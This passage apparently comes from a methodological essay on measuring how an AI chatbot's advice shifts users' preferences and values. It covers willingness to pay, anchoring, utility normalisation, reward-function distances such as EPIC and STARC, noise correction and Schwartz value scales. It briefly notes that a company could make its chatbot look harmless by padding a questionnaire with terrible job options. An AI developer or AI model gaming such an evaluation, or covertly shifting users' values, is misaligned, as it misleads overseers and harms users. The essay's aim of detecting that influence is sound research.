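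Individual answers were much less stable. After three years, only 38% of patients chose the same amount as at the start, while 15% chose an amount at least two steps lower on the card and 14% at least two steps higher. Only 16% gave the same answer all four times. The average stayed stable because the rises and falls cancelled out. The 60% fall in Ana's trial is far larger than any drift in these averages, but an individual patient's answer could easily move from £20 to £30 without a treatment causing the change.

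Dental cleaning, unlike social benefit, is a familiar service with a known price, but choice experiments on less familiar goods have often given stable results too. Kessels (2023), in *Stability of stated preferences*, reports that earlier retests, done minutes to years later and nearly all on environmental policy, mostly gave similar results. Only a handful of studies had examined radical changes in circumstances. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2017), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability*, surveyed the same people three times in two years and found that those who felt more certain of their choices repeated them more often.

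Willingness to pay can also differ sharply between the arms of a trial. *What, who and when?* describes a choice experiment among patients in the Medman trial, some of whom had a pharmacist as well as their doctor review their medicines. Patients in the intervention group would have paid £3.52 for the pharmacist's involvement, while the control group valued it at −£56.47, meaning they would have wanted compensation for it. Experience of the service may have made patients value it more. Within the intervention group, those still receiving the service after 24 months valued it at £41.55 and the others at −£34.25, but this comparison is much weaker evidence of such an effect, because patients who liked the service may have kept using it for that reason.

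### Arbitrary prices and imaginary money

Even a stable price may not reflect a stable preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates, a cordless keyboard and a trackball. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak draw might hold them to their answer. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, so they apparently knew which they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

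Ariely and colleagues think that people try to keep later answers consistent with their first. If so, some of the stability in retests comes only from people remembering what they said before. An anchor that tripled Ana's prices would turn a $200 fall into a $600 fall but leave the percentage unchanged, so the percentage is more trustworthy than the dollar amount. But the chatbot could distort the percentage too if it supplied the anchor, for instance by remarking that $100 a month is a lot to give up for a good cause. Only the treated group would see that number, so subtracting the control group's change would not remove its effect.

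Later studies found weaker anchoring. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022), in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, asked 786 visitors to a Warsaw shopping centre what they would pay for a hand-painted mug, after mentioning a price of either 10 or 60 zlotys. When the question was hypothetical, the higher anchor raised the average answer from 34 to 49 zlotys. When visitors might really have to buy the mug, the averages were 15 and 16. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the anchor is a random number or people have incentives to answer well. The students with the social security numbers had both a random anchor and real incentives, so their result looks unusual. However, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of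 prices and, according to Brzozowicz and Krawczyk, found no reduction from incentives, though few of those studies had used any.

In the mug experiment, hypothetical answers were also two to three times as high as real bids. An earlier review of 77 studies, which Brzozowicz and Krawczyk cite, found a median excess of 39%. A constant excess of 39% would turn a true shift of −$180 into −$250 without affecting the percentage or d. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk doubt that the excess is constant, and it probably isn't for social benefit. Ana may have said $300 partly because it made her sound generous. If the chatbot persuaded her that there is nothing shameful about wanting a good salary, her answer could fall while her real willingness to pay stayed the same.

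Making people actually pay would reduce this problem. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants bid up to $15 for access to the AI model whose writing they preferred. The researchers explained the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule but never carried out the transactions, and they accept that the bids are best treated as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised. It would also be hard to sell Ana a more useful job, which is one reason some experiments with AI chatbots measure donations instead.

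### Quantity, direction and income

The amount people will pay rises surprisingly little with the quantity they are buying. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a study of car safety devices in which people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. If Ana answered the same way, before the advice she would pay $300 for one point of social benefit but only $360 for three, or $120 a point. After the advice she would pay $100 for one point and $120 for three, or $40 a point. Her price per point would fall by $200 if she were asked about one point but by only $80 if she were asked about three, although the fall is two thirds in both cases. A dollar figure is hard to interpret unless the researcher also states the quantity.

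The price people name also depends on the other sums in the question. In one of Baron's experiments, people would pay about $16 to save an hour's travel when buying a $90 CD player and $29 when buying a $270 television, although an hour should be worth the same in both cases. Similarly, Ana might name a higher price in March only because the jobs under discussion paid more than those in January. A trial should therefore keep the quantities and salaries in its questions fixed. Baron also suggests showing people their inconsistencies and letting them resolve them. In a study of health valuations, people did not seriously object, and their corrected answers agreed better across methods. But working through the contradictions might change what someone wants, so both groups would need the same exercise.

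People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Before accepting a job, Ana considers how much pay she would sacrifice for another point of benefit. If she took offer B and the employer then proposed to make the work less useful, she would consider how much extra pay she wanted in return. She might say $500 without having become any more idealistic. Part of the gap arises because her income limits what she can pay but not what she can demand. Misunderstanding may also contribute, since Späth's participants asked too much even for an object with a stated cash value. Comparing a buying price from January with a selling price from March would mix this gap with any shift in her preferences.

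Poorer people usually name lower prices for the same thing. The dental patients who were exempt from charges, often because of low income, offered between £3.50 and £4.74 less than the others, when the average offer was about £20. Random assignment balances incomes at the start of a trial, but the intervention can disturb that balance. A chatbot that helped its users into better-paid jobs would make $100 matter less to them and raise all the prices they name. Dollar averages also give more influence to people who can afford large sums. If a wealthy user's price fell from $1,000 to $900 and a poor user's from $100 to zero, both drops would change the average equally, though only the poor user had stopped valuing social benefit.

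### Refusing to name a price

Some people think it is wrong to trade moral values for money and write zero in protest. Counting these answers as real zeros can reverse the result. If Ana had written zero in protest in January and then named $100 in March, her willingness to pay would seem to have risen, even if the chatbot had only made her more comfortable with the question. *Comparing how patients value and respond to information on risk*, a trial among dental patients, used follow-up questions to separate people who rejected the task from people who saw no value in what was on offer. Van der Pol and colleagues had no room for such questions in their survey. They repeated the analysis without the zeros, which made little difference, but only 21 of their 909 patients had answered zero at the start.

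Refusals would probably be more common for social benefit than for dental cleaning. Excluding people who refuse removes some of those with the strongest moral commitments. If the chatbot makes refusal more or less likely, excluding them also undermines the random assignment, as dropouts do. The share of people who refuse is therefore worth reporting as a separate result.

Choice experiments have the same problem. If someone always takes the most useful job, whatever it pays, their choices provide no evidence that money matters to them. The estimated weight on money then approaches zero, so their estimated willingness to pay has no upper limit. That may describe their preferences accurately, but an average can't include an unlimited value.

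### Time and risk instead of money

The shift can also be measured in free time instead of money. Ana would originally have given up 1.5 free hours a week for a point of social benefit, since a point was worth 3 to her and an hour 2. After the intervention, she would have given up half an hour. An inheritance that halved the value of $100 to her would leave both figures unchanged. But if she had a baby and free time became twice as valuable to her, the original 1.5 hours would fall to 0.75, even though she would still pay $300. Comparing the results in both units helps show which weight has changed.

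Health economists use time this way in a method called the time trade-off. They ask, for example, how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain illness. An answer of eight years gives life with the illness a value of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

The standard gamble uses risk instead, like the traveller's lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. A patient chooses between living with the illness for certain and a treatment that either cures or kills. If the patient is indifferent when the chance of a cure is 80%, the illness again has a value of 0.8. Ana could similarly choose between one more point of social benefit for certain and a gamble that wins her either six free hours a week or nothing. Six hours are worth 12 to her, and a point of social benefit is worth 3 before the advice and 1 after it. She should therefore be indifferent when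 the chance of winning is 25% before the advice (3 ÷ 12) and about 8% after it (1 ÷ 12).

These figures assume that Ana judges gambles by their expected utility. If the chatbot made her more cautious, she would want a higher chance of winning before giving up the certain benefit, and social benefit would seem more valuable to her than before. Baron adds that people give certainty special weight and treat the probabilities between zero and one as more alike than they are. Ana might then have to lower the chance she names by more than two thirds to express the same drop in the value of a benefit point, which would exaggerate the shift.

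The comparison outcome also influences the answers. How bad it is to lose sight in one eye, relative to death, should follow from how bad it is relative to total blindness and how bad total blindness is relative to death. But in the research that Baron cites, people adjusted their answers too little when the comparison outcome changed. Ana might do the same if the prize were six free hours in January and twelve in March. Her chance should halve because the prize has doubled, but if it fell only from 25% to 20%, a point of social benefit would appear to have risen from 1.5 free hours to 2.4.

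## Distances between utility functions

Willingness to pay measures one trade-off at a time. With twenty attributes instead of three, Ana would have nineteen prices to compare before and after the advice. A utility distance combines such changes into one number that measures how far apart two utility functions are.

Before subtracting one utility function from another, a researcher has to normalise both, which means fixing the zero and the unit by the same rule. Ana's utilities for offers A, B, C and D fell by 4, 16, 6 and 2, so the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is 17.7. If her later utilities had been recorded in units half as large, as 124, 116, 130 and 112, the distance would be 107, even though these numbers imply exactly the same choices, including choices between lotteries. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*,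 a paper on comparing the goals of artificial agents, that two functions that rank everything in reverse order can also be almost zero apart if all their numbers are tiny.

### Choosing a common scale

So far, $100 of monthly pay has counted as 1 both before and after the advice. Economists have proposed similar rules for comparing different people's utilities. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes one by Fleurbaey and Zuber, which scales everyone's utility so that a little extra money is worth the same to each person at the poverty line.

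A common alternative sets the worst option at 0 and the best at 1. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) calls this the normalised utility function. On this scale, Ana's utilities for A, B, C and D are 0.50, 1, 0.81 and 0 before the advice and 0.67, 0.22, 1 and 0 after it. All four offers lost value in money, but A and C gained on the 0-to-1 scale because they moved closer to the top of the range.

The scales also differ in whether they show how much is at stake. The gap between Ana's best and worst offers shrank from $1,600 a month to $900, so her choice of job now matters less to her in money terms. Setting both gaps to 1 hides this, and so does equalising the variance of the utilities, the rule that *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively recommends from six candidates. The paper's aim is a scale that gives different people, or different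 moral theories, an equal say in a decision. Ignoring how much each has at stake makes sense for that purpose, but a loss of interest in the outcome may be one of the changes that a study of preference shifts is meant to detect.

Normalising the weights instead of the utilities can make unchanged preferences appear to shift. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which uses people's answers to design rules for allocating donor hearts, scales the weights so that either their sum or their Euclidean length is 1. If Ana's weights must sum to 1, pay rises from 0.17 to 0.25 and free time from 0.33 to 0.50, although she values both as before. The angle between her old and new weights also depends on the units of the attributes. It is 29 degrees when pay is in hundreds of dollars and 11 degrees when it is in thousands. Comparing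 utilities of whole job offers avoids this dependence.

The choice of normalisation can even change which of two shifts is larger. Suppose Ana's weight on social benefit had risen from 3 to 6 instead of falling to 1. In money, the rise ($300) is larger than the fall ($200). On the 0-to-1 scale, the rise is smaller, with a Euclidean distance of 0.36 against 0.82 for the fall, because the rise only reinforces her existing preference for B. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, found no rule of thumb for choosing a scale and called distances that depend on one "rather ad-hoc".

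### Four distances for Ana

The Kendall distance is the share of pairs of options that the two functions rank differently, so it needs no scale. Ana's four offers form six pairs. She used to prefer B to both A and C and now prefers both to B, so two of the six pairs flip and the distance is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013) reports that a film recommender gave more accurate recommendations when it matched people with similar tastes by this measure than by the usual correlation.

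Counting flipped pairs ignores how strongly Ana feels about each pair and where in the ranking the flips occur. In *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2022) propose instead counting the menus in which a person's choice changes, where a menu is any selection of two or more options. In their example with five options, swapping the top two changes the choice in eight menus, while swapping the bottom two changes it in only one. Ana's four offers can form 11 menus, and her choice changes in 6 of them. If C had dropped to last place while B stayed first, two pairs would also have flipped, but her choice would have changed in only 3 menus.

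The Pearson distance uses the utilities themselves. It starts from ρ, the correlation between the utilities before and after:

Pearson distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 when the two functions imply the same preferences, including those over lotteries, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ana's ρ is 0.47, so her distance is √(0.53 ÷ 2), or about 0.51. Adding a constant to either function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the functions don't need to be normalised first. This also means the distance doesn't reflect the stakes, and would still be 0.51 if the best and worst jobs were only $10 a month apart. A correlation of 0.47 corresponds to an angle of 62 degrees, which is why some researchers describe a shift in someone's values as a rotation.

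Regret measures how much worse off someone would be if they acted on the wrong utility function. For Ana, it is the difference in value between B and C given earlier, which is $300 a month by her old weights and $700 by her new ones. Regret is in units that matter to her, but it depends on which weights are used to value the options, and it is zero for any shift that leaves her choice unchanged.

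The last method compares choice probabilities. With the logit model from the previous section and a consistency s of 0.5, Ana would originally have chosen B 81% of the time and C 18%. After the advice, she would choose C 79% of the time, A 18% and B only 2%. One way to compare these probabilities is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p is an option's probability before the advice, q its probability after it and m the average of the two, then:

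divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m)

The divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap, and Ana's is 0.55. It doesn't reflect changes in her preferences among options she would hardly ever choose. It also depends on both her preferences and how consistently she chooses. If s were 0.25 on both occasions, the same change in her weights would give a divergence of only 0.23. If her weights had not changed but s had fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, the divergence would be 0.04 instead of 0.

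The table compares Ana's actual shift with two hypothetical ones.

| Measure | Weight falls from 3 to 2.3 | Weight falls from 3 to 1 | Weight rises from 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in price of a benefit point | −$70 | −$200 | +$300 |
| Euclidean distance, 0-to-1 scale | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Kendall distance | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pearson distance | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Regret of her new choice, by old weights | $300 | $300 | $0 |
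| Regret of her old choice, by new weights | $50 | $700 | $0 |
| Choice-probability divergence (s = 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Her actual shift is at least as large as the smaller fall on every measure, but the rank of the rise to 6 varies. The rise is the largest of the three shifts when measured in price, the second largest on the Euclidean and Pearson distances, and the smallest on the other four measures. It is zero on three of those four. Regret by the old weights is the same for both falls because she takes C after either one.

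*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues for limits on how far an AI system may move people's preferences, and bases the choice of distance on how those preferences are represented. It suggests Euclidean distance for a list of weights and Jensen-Shannon divergence for probabilities. If researchers can't observe the preferences, they can compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't determine which distance to use for Ana, because her preferences could be represented in any of these ways.

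### Distances with a guarantee

Computer scientists measure such distances between reward functions. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step an artificial agent takes, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. For complicated tasks, programmers often train a system to infer the reward function from human behaviour or judgements, so they need to know how far the result is from what people want. Watching the agent may not reveal this. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unavailable, and then it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

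The EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance first removes differences that can't affect the best course of action. One of these is potential shaping, which adds points for every step towards a goal and subtracts them for every step back. Over a whole journey these points cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting position, so they don't change which route is best. EPIC then computes the Pearson distance between what remains, which doesn't change if either function is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it.

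EPIC distance bounds regret. If the distance between two reward functions is small, an agent that perfectly optimises one can't do very badly on the other. The possible loss also depends on the scale of the rewards and on how well the situations used to compute the distance cover those the agent will encounter.

A similar bound can be derived for a person choosing from a list of options. Let S be the square root of the summed squared deviations of the old utilities from their average, which is 12.1 for Ana. Then, if she follows her new utilities:

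largest possible loss by the old weights ≤ 2√2 × S × Pearson distance

If her weight had fallen only to 2.3, the distance would be 0.117 and the bound about 4 units, or $400 a month. The actual loss from switching to C would be $300, so the bound is fairly tight. With her actual distance of 0.51, however, the bound is about $1,760, which is useless because her best and worst offers were only $1,600 apart. The bound is therefore informative about harm only when the distance is small.

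Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC can't guarantee that a loss will be small relative to what is at stake. A loss of $300 is minor if the best and worst available outcomes are $10,000 apart, and serious if they are $350 apart. They therefore divide regret by the range between the best and worst outcomes. By her old weights, Ana loses 3 of 16 units (19%) by taking C. By her new weights, she would lose 7 of 9 units (78%) by staying with B. They also consider every pair of courses of action, in case the best one is unavailable. If someone else had already taken job C, Ana's new weights would lead her to choose A over B, and she would lose $800 by her old weights, or half the range.

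Skalse and colleagues propose distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which remove an irrelevant difference that EPIC leaves in. When an action can lead to several outcomes by chance, moving reward from one outcome to another does not matter if the average stays the same. After removing such differences, STARC scales the reward functions to a standard size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all courses of action in the same way. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret relative to the range, and a large distance guarantees that some choice has large regret. EPIC does not provide the second guarantee. They also prove that any two distances with both guarantees agree up to constant factors, though these factors can be large enough to matter in practice.

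One study tested 223 ways of computing a distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small simulated worlds. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, and that of the comparable version of STARC was 0.856. The choice of normalisation mattered more than the choice between EPIC and STARC, since one unsuitable combination of normalisation and distance reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

Much of this is simpler for people making a single choice. Ana takes one job, with no intermediate steps, so there is no shaping to remove. Skalse and colleagues show that for such choices it is enough to set one option's utility to 0 and scale the utilities to a standard length. But researchers have to estimate Ana's utilities from her answers, whereas a program can look up an artificial agent's reward for any situation. The guarantees also assume that people choose according to their utility function.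 Someone who chooses inconsistently, or who doesn't judge lotteries by their expected utility, could lose more than the bound allows.

### Which options to include

Leaving out offer D raises Ana's Pearson distance from 0.51 to 0.85, even though she ranks D last both before and after the advice. Suppose she also had a fifth offer that paid $2,000, with two free hours and no social benefit, and was worth 24 units to her both times.

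| Offers compared | Kendall distance | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| A, B, C, D and the fifth offer | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Everyone dislikes terrible jobs, so adding them to the questionnaire makes any two people look more alike. A company could make its chatbot seem harmless by including many of them. Weighting the offers unequally has a similar effect. If D counted for 10% and the other three offers for 30% each, the Pearson distance would be 0.65. Ha and colleagues call the choice of which alternatives to include "a subtle issue", which seems to understate the problem.

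The list can also be too narrow. To find EPIC's weak point, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage, which was identical to the true one except near a single spot, where it offered more reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true function was 0.00005 when they sampled situations from an expert agent that went straight to the goal, 0.017 with an agent moving at random, and 0.397 with a mixture of the two. Yet an agent trained on Mirage performed about as badly as one trained on the worst of the other reward functions in the experiment. Similarly, a questionnaire about ordinary job offers would miss a chatbot's influence on rarer decisions, such as whether to report a dangerous employer.

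Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible situations. Including impossible situations wastes part of the sample. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a successor to EPIC that uses knowledge of the environment to avoid judging a learned reward function on situations far from its training data, where it may be unreliable. People may likewise have poorly formed preferences about jobs that nobody could offer them.

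A trial should fix the list of options and their weights at the start and use them for both groups on both occasions. If the researchers instead used whatever offers each person had at the time, a change in the job market could alter the distance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* raises a related objection to rescaling within each set of options. When several rescaled functions are combined into one decision, the result can favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

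### Why noise looks like a shift

Even with a well-chosen list, errors in Ana's answers show up in the distances as change. Suppose her true price for a benefit point stays at $300 and each answer has the standard error of $82 calculated earlier. B and C tie at $240, so an answer more than $60 too low reverses their order. If the errors are normally distributed, two surveys would differ on whether B or C is her first choice 36% of the time. Her Kendall distance would average 0.08, although it should be zero because her preferences haven't changed.

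The problem grows with the number of things measured. Suppose a questionnaire scores 19 separate values, and the difference between a person's two scores on each has a standard deviation of 0.5 from error alone. *Distance-based classification of samples of unequal sensitivity can recover the signal-to-noise ratio* (2026), a paper on astronomical data, gives the general formula. Independent noise adds its variance to the squared distance once for every dimension:

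expected squared distance = true squared distance + number of values × noise variance = 0 + 19 × 0.5² = 4.75

Measurement error inflates the Euclidean distance between a person's estimated utilities before and after an intervention. If two surveys each estimate 19 values, and error gives each before-and-after difference a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared distance is 19 × 0.25 = 4.75 even when nothing has changed. The person would appear to have moved by about 2.18. If one of the values had really shifted by 0.5, the distance would be only slightly larger, at about 2.24. Errors shared by both surveys reduce the inflation. For example, if people remember and repeat their earlier answers, the distance looks smaller than it would with independent errors.

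Estimating the distance between artificial agents' reward functions from samples can also make it look larger than it is. Skalse and colleagues compared two equivalent reward functions for a simulated robot arm. The true distance was zero, but the estimate was about 0.9, more than half the estimate of 1.7 for a reward function and its exact opposite. They suspect the estimate was too high because it adds up absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order, so they may be good enough for ranking them but not for judging whether any change occurred.

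Surveying more people doesn't reduce the distance produced by noise if researchers calculate a distance for each person and then average the distances. With 500 people, that average would still be about 2.2. If they first average everyone's scores and then calculate one distance between the two averages, noise produces a distance of only about 0.1. Kanwal and Tran also average first, defining an AI system's influence as the distance between expected preferences with the system and expected preferences under some baseline. The disadvantage of averaging first is that opposite shifts cancel out.

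#### Comparing with a control group

A control group shows how large the distance is without the intervention. If the controls' average distance is 2.2, the chatbot users' distances must exceed 2.2 to count as evidence of an effect. Neuroscientists use a similar correction when comparing patterns of brain activity. They subtract the distances between repeated measurements under the same condition from the distances between different conditions (*Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, 2026).

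The controls' squared distance should be subtracted from the users' squared distance, because the noise adds to the squares. Suppose the chatbot shifts one of the 19 values by 2 points and leaves the others alone. The users' expected squared distance is then 4.75 + 4 = 8.75, and the controls' is 4.75. The difference is 4, and its square root is 2, the size of the actual shift. Subtracting the unsquared distances would give 2.96 − 2.18, or only about 0.8.

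The correction fails if the chatbot makes people answer more or less carefully, since the two groups would then have different amounts of noise. Natural drift can also distort the result. In the first trial described above, the average weight on social benefit fell by 0.8 among users and by 0.2 among controls, so the shift attributable to the chatbot was 0.6. Subtracting the squares instead gives 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60, whose square root is 0.77. This is too large because the drift and the chatbot's effect were in the same direction, and squaring their sum counts part of the drift as effect. For group averages, it is therefore better to subtract the controls' change, with its sign, before calculating the distance.

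#### Splitting the questions in half

The bias can also be removed without a control group, by estimating each change twice from independent data and multiplying the two estimates together. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) traces the bias to squaring, which multiplies each error by itself and so always gives a positive number.

Suppose a researcher estimates from half of the questions about social benefit that Ana's price fell by $220, and from the other half that it fell by $180. The product, 39,600, estimates the squared shift, and its square root gives a shift of about $199. If her price had not really changed, one half might show a rise of $70 and the other a fall of $40, giving a product of −2,800. Negative results look odd for a squared distance, but when nothing has changed they balance the positive ones over many repetitions, so the estimate averages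 zero. With several values, the researcher calculates a product for each and adds them up.

The corrected squared distance is unbiased but still noisy. In the example with 19 values, each half contains fewer questions, so its errors are larger. One person's corrected squared distance would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A real shift of 2 points in a single value adds 4 to the squared distance, which is less than two standard deviations and easy to miss. Averaging over 500 people reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1.

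The errors in the two halves also have to be independent. If Ana was in a bad mood on the day of the second survey, both halves might show the same false drop. Spreading the questions over different days would help. The method suits the squared Euclidean distance, but according to *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, it can't remove the bias from the Pearson distance in the same way.

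Incomplete questionnaires also create false distances. Ha and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 44 students answered 42 questions about gambles on how long they would live. The answers narrow down each student's utility function but don't fully determine it, so the method averages the distance over all the functions that fit each person's answers. Two students with identical answers therefore still come out some distance apart, which is reasonable because they might disagree about something nobody asked. But if Ana gave identical answers in January and March, the method would still give a distance between them, even though there was no evidence that her preferences had shifted.

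#### Fixing a direction in advance

Researchers who know what kind of shift they are looking for can avoid using distances. If they suspect that a chatbot makes people care less about helping others, they can state this before the trial and measure only the change in how much people care about helping others. This change can be positive or negative, so errors cancel in the average and researchers can subtract the control group's change.

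In the example with 19 values, the noise in one person's score has a standard deviation of 0.5. A real 2-point fall in the chosen value would be four times that size, but it would raise the overall distance only from about 2.2 to 3.0. The direction can also combine several values, such as a fall in helping others and a rise in personal success. Researchers have to choose the direction before they see the results, because one chosen to fit the observed changes would pick up noise again.

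A score along a fixed direction does not measure other changes. If the chatbot did not change people's concern for others but made them much more obedient to authority, the score would stay near zero. A study could use a predicted direction as its main measure and a bias-corrected distance to look for unexpected shifts.

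## Repeated surveys of attitudes and values

Scoring a predicted change, such as caring less about helping others, usually involves a rating scale. For example, Ana might be asked how important it is that her job helps other people, and answer 80 out of 100 in January and 60 in March. Ratings are easy to collect, and people can give them without putting a dollar value on their principles. However, a point on the scale doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a dollar does, so the 20-point fall could reflect a change in how Ana uses the scale rather than in her values.

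### Following the same people

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions in several rounds, or waves. Surveying new people each time is easier but doesn't show who changed. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, dropped the question. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses this example to introduce two explanations of such trends: people may have changed their minds, or younger people with different opinions may have replaced older people who died. A panel can distinguish between the two because it follows individuals.

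When people drop out of a panel, its average answer can shift even if nobody's views change. Suppose 100 chatbot users give an average rating of 70 in the first wave. The 20 most idealistic, who averaged 90, then leave because they find the chatbot's advice cynical. The other 80 averaged 65 in the first wave, so even if their ratings stay the same, the panel's average falls by 5 points. Researchers therefore compare answers only among people who stayed, and check whether the leavers' first answers were unusual and whether one study group lost more people than the other. They can also give more weight to stayers who resemble the leavers. But Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, warn that weighting may hide lasting change if some unmeasured factor makes people both leave the panel and change their views.

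A scale from 0 to 100 can record smaller changes than a choice between "agree" and "disagree". In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examined 609 survey questions from five countries and found more lasting change on questions with more answer options, probably because those questions make small changes easier to detect. But the steps on a finer scale are not necessarily equal. Moving from 50 to 60 may take a smaller change in attitude than moving from 90 to 100, yet an average counts both as 10 points.

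### The Schwartz questionnaire

Value drift concerns priorities that guide many kinds of choice, so a rating of one job attribute can't establish it. The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire is the most detailed questionnaire in Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*. It consists of 57 one-sentence portraits of people, such as someone who finds it important never to annoy anyone. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, usually from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Three portraits measure each of 19 values, and most people finish in four to eight minutes.

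The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Caring for others and wanting equality for everyone lie opposite personal success and power over people. If Ana's priorities had shifted in general, her ratings should fall on one side and rise on the other. The portraits mention no particular setting, so they are suitable for detecting value drift. To measure Ana's priorities at work, researchers can change the instructions to ask about work.

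Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.72 for the 19 values, ranging from 0.48 to 0.84. These figures measure how closely answers to the three portraits for a value agree on one occasion. They are not test-retest correlations, so they can't simply replace the 0.7 in the earlier calculation of Ana's reliable change.

#### Subtracting the average rating

Some people give high ratings to everything. People who give every portrait the same rating, whether 5 or 3, have expressed no priorities. Schwartz therefore recommends centring, or subtracting each person's average rating from all their scores. The table shows the effect on Ana's scores, using only four values.

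| | Helping others | Security | Independence | Success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, ratings | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| January, centred | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| March, everything one point lower | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| The same, centred | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| March, only success higher | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, centred | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

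If Ana rates everything one point lower in March, perhaps because she is in a bad mood, centring removes the difference. But if she rates only success higher, her centred score for helping others falls from 1.5 to 1.0, even though she gave helping others the top rating both times. Centred scores add up to zero, so a higher rating for one value lowers the centred scores of all the others. The effect is weaker with 19 values, where a two-point rise in one rating lowers each of the other centred scores by about 0.1.

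A report that a chatbot made people care less about others is therefore incomplete without the uncentred ratings. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), a trial with AI chatbots, gives both centred and uncentred ratings. Its main measure is the average rating for values that serve the person's own interests minus the average for values that concern other people. Centring doesn't change this difference, because it subtracts the same number from both averages.

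Centring also removes any real change in how much people care about values in general. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, think that the average rating partly reflects how much a person lives by values. Among 54,673 Europeans, people with higher average ratings were somewhat more likely to feel that their lives had direction (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). The average hardly predicted how often they attended religious services (0.07). These correlations are modest, and a tendency to agree with everything would account for part of them. Still, a trial should report the average rating as a separate result, because a chatbot that lowered users' ratings of all 19 values by the same amount would leave their centred scores unchanged.

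People may remember their earlier answers when they see the same portraits again. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by dividing the 57 portraits into three sets of 19, one portrait per value, and using a different set each time. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores from a single set correlated with scores from the whole questionnaire at 0.88 to 0.97. However, average scores differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, about the size of the shifts later found in the trial. If everybody had answered the sets in the same order, the change of portraits would have looked like a change in values, so Rahman and colleagues varied the order and corrected for the remaining differences.

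### When people use the scale differently

Comparing two surveys assumes that the same priorities produce the same answers both times, a property called measurement invariance. The usual way to test it treats each answer as a combination of the underlying value and features of the question:

answer = starting level + slope × underlying value + error

Metric invariance means that the slope stays the same, so a given difference in the value produces the same difference in answers. Scalar invariance means that the starting level stays the same too. A change in the average answer shows a change in the average value only if scalar invariance holds.

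Researchers have mostly tested measurement invariance across countries. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews work on an older, 21-portrait version of the questionnaire. That version was meant to measure ten values, but researchers could separate only seven. Those seven showed metric but not scalar invariance, so comparing countries' averages may not be meaningful.

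The same problem can arise between January and March. Suppose the chatbot makes one of the three portraits for helping others sound naive, and users rate it half a point lower without caring any less about others. The test can detect this because ratings of the other two portraits don't change. But if all three sound naive, their ratings fall together, as they would if people cared less, and no statistical test of these answers can tell the two cases apart.

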